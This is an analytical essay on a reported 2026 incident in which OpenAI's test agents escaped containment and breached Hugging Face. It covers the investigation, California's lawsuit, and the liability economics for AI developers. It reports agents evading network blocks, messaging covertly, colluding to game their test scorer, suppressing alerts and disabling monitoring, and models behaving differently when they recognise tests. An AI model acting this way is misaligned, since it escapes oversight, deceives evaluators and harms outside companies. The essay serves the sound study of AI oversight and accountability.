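In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot".

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. According to its own report, as summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, staff noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet and blocked their access, but the agents kept finding other ways out through May and June. In early July their activity crashed a shared system, and the people who rebuilt it did not realise that the agents had been using it to exchange messages. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other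 Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The incident is evidence of weak precautions, but it's hard to say how strong that evidence is, because nobody knows how often a careful developer would have had the same accident. Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller incidents of their own.

To investigate, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, and that the agents had worked together for days on tricking the software that scored their test (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

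The investigators also state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had set the terms, and the Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the investigators could read the agents' logs only in the company's offices and that their detailed work covered one week of the roughly two-month episode. The investigation largely left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks was probably more important for judging how serious the episode was. OpenAI published its own report on the whole two months and said the collaboration set an important precedent.

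The three researchers had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they did not notice the model lying but were not confident they would have. Wijk complained mainly that the AI analysis was credulous and often accepted the agents' own reasoning.

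The investigators had deeper access than auditors get at Brundage and colleagues' first level of assurance, but for days instead of weeks. They were studying how the agents behaved. They were not studying how much OpenAI had spent on containing the agents or who had decided to go ahead with the tests, both of which a court in a negligence case would need to know. The week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR had already urged developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder.

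### What California has to prove

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims, neither of which is for a fine under SB 53.

One claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, requires the state to prove that OpenAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested models under strict control, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A court would have to compare what OpenAI said with what it did, which is easier than deciding how much safety effort would have been right.

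The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which under California law must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This argument resembles Shavell's comparison of the cost of care with the expected harm it prevents, so the court may need to estimate both.

California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to OpenAI's own report, staff knew in May that agents could reach the internet, which supports the state's claim. It is less clear that they should have expected the agents to attack another company.

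California's suit against OpenAI combines outcome-based and action-based penalties. The state sued after a harmful event, but it has to prove bad conduct and can seek more than Hugging Face's losses. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. A court might have trouble finding such profits, because the agents were running in an internal test.

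The state also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those cases each counted as one violation, the two entities would owe $400,000 together. They would need about 67,000 violations to reach the running example's $333 million fine. A court could find that many if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, so how it counts violations may matter more than the amount charged for each.

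Bonta has described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents, but these are cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. The number is also a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with its rivals, since a company that monitors more closely finds more incidents.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has cooperated with the state. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on either side's claims. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over more information, and the state might then learn more about the company's safety effort than METR could in six days.

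Private groups have gone further and sued five developers at once under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups ask for court orders, not damages. Their claims, like the state's, are untested.

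### Why OpenAI changed its practices

OpenAI made expensive changes after July. The order of events gives some clues about the reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | SB 53's fines take effect |
| May and June | OpenAI blocks one way to the internet, but agents find others |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI discloses it |
| 4 August | Attorneys general of several states write to OpenAI |
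| Mid-August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September | California opens a formal investigation |
| 20 September | A model in training gets limited internet access, and OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned |
| 16 November | California sues |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its new safety cases and reviews |

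The August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two-week pause.

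OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It prepares safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes, whereas British oil companies had to get a regulator to accept their safety cases.

Some of these changes look like a direct response to the break-in. OpenAI restricted what its models could do in research clusters soon afterward, and the new rules address the weaknesses the agents had exploited. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of its internal data, which a company would want to prevent even if no law existed.

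OpenAI's pause in September followed an escape that, as far as is known, hurt nobody. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model had got around the network controls through a configuration error. After similar discoveries in May, OpenAI had blocked a route and carried on. By September it was treating a near miss as a reason to stop, although its models had also become more capable since May.

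Legal pressure also came early. In a letter of 4 August, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The suit came too late to explain the main changes, but the investigation before it may have influenced them.

The fines in SB 53 probably did not prompt the pause. They had been in force since January, and were already in force when OpenAI noticed the first escapes and kept going. They are also small compared with the cost of delay. If an 11-day pause delayed the model from the earlier example, which earns $4 billion a year, the developer would lose about $120 million. A developer would not accept that cost to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might to avoid a large judgment, a stricter law or a loss of customers.

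OpenAI said it also paused in August because of early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. It might therefore have paused even without the break-in.

OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is just as hard to interpret. The company announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the delay. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to press interviews that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision a normal part of business, because users would not have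 liked the model.

Researchers cannot use timing to separate these causes, because the harm, publicity and official letters all arrived within a few weeks. Boomhower could compare Texas oil producers with those in Louisiana, but no similar group of AI developers had a break-in and faced no threat of penalties, or faced that threat without having had a break-in. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. They follow the same news, and most of them face the same laws. No developer has yet paid a penalty for a catastrophe, so nobody has observed how a developer responds to paying one.

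Most information about the changes also comes from OpenAI. The pauses and the withheld release are believable because they were expensive, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of the safety cases. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is a sign of candour, but it also suggests that the new safeguards did not always work.

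### Evaluators' access and models that recognise tests

Outside evaluators see only what a developer lets them see. According to The Indian Express, METR's team learned only on its last day at OpenAI how the agents had organised themselves. A slightly shorter visit might have missed this. The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on good relationships with the companies, which gives them a reason to avoid offending those companies.

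Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, thinks developers could give outsiders much more access. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that make them also have intellectual property to protect.

More access would not solve every problem. According to the Associated Press, California's suit cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. One reason to expect this is that models tend to distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

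A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a comparison between two models. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of the situations it classifies as real and 2 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 10 percent of tests, the tester will see attacks in about 18 percent of runs. If a newer model correctly classifies 80 percent of tests and is otherwise identical, the tester will see attacks in fewer than 6 percent. The measured attack rate would fall by about two-thirds, even though both models would behave the same way in real use.

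A tester can partly correct for this by excluding runs in which the model mentions a test, but that does not help when the model recognises the test without mentioning it. Such runs would narrow the gap between how often careful and careless developers are flagged, so a regulator that fines developers based on test results would need to impose larger fines.

### What victims could collect from Anthropic

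In October 2026 Anthropic publicly filed for an IPO. People familiar with the matter expected it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Even the lower figure exceeds the $1.33 trillion threshold in the running example, so the company might seem rich enough for liability to work.

A court could not collect a company's market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares and depends on the profits investors expect. Those profits are so uncertain that the expected range spanned $500 billion. After a disaster, much of the expected profit would disappear, and shareholders normally do not have to pay a company's debts with their own money.

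Cash is a better guide to how much Anthropic could pay. The company had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint. It hoped to sell roughly $100 billion in shares. If it received all of that and had spent nothing since June, it would have about $232 billion, enough to cover 2.3 percent of the harm in a $10 trillion disaster. Even so, only two companies other than banks held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

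Anthropic has also committed much of its future money. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in contractual obligations. Many of these are long-term contracts for computing power that it cannot cancel. If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers would have claims on its assets alongside the victims.

For the largest disasters this would make little difference, because the victims' claims would be much larger than the suppliers'. It could matter a great deal for the $100 billion accident. If such an accident bankrupted the company, the suppliers claimed the full $895.4 billion and the $232 billion was divided in proportion to the claims, the victims would get about $23 billion. This is close to a worst case, because in practice the suppliers could sell their computing power to someone else and would claim less. But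 a developer that could pay for such an accident while solvent might not be able to pay if the accident also drove away its customers.

Market value matters more for deterrence than for compensation. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion, the middle of the expected range. If a disaster made its shares worthless, its owners would lose all of that, even if victims collected only $232 billion. With the odds in the running example, high effort would reduce the expected loss from the other $1.52 trillion by about $228 million a year. This is more than the $200 million the effort costs, so the company would have reason to make it even without a legal penalty. Liability for the remaining $232 billion would add only about $35 million a year to that incentive.

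That is some reason for optimism, but it assumes that the people in charge believe the odds and care about the owners' losses. It also assumes that investors could tell which company caused the disaster; otherwise, the careless developer might lose no more than its rivals.

Insurance would add little. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Insurers have also been excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 American states,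 according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.
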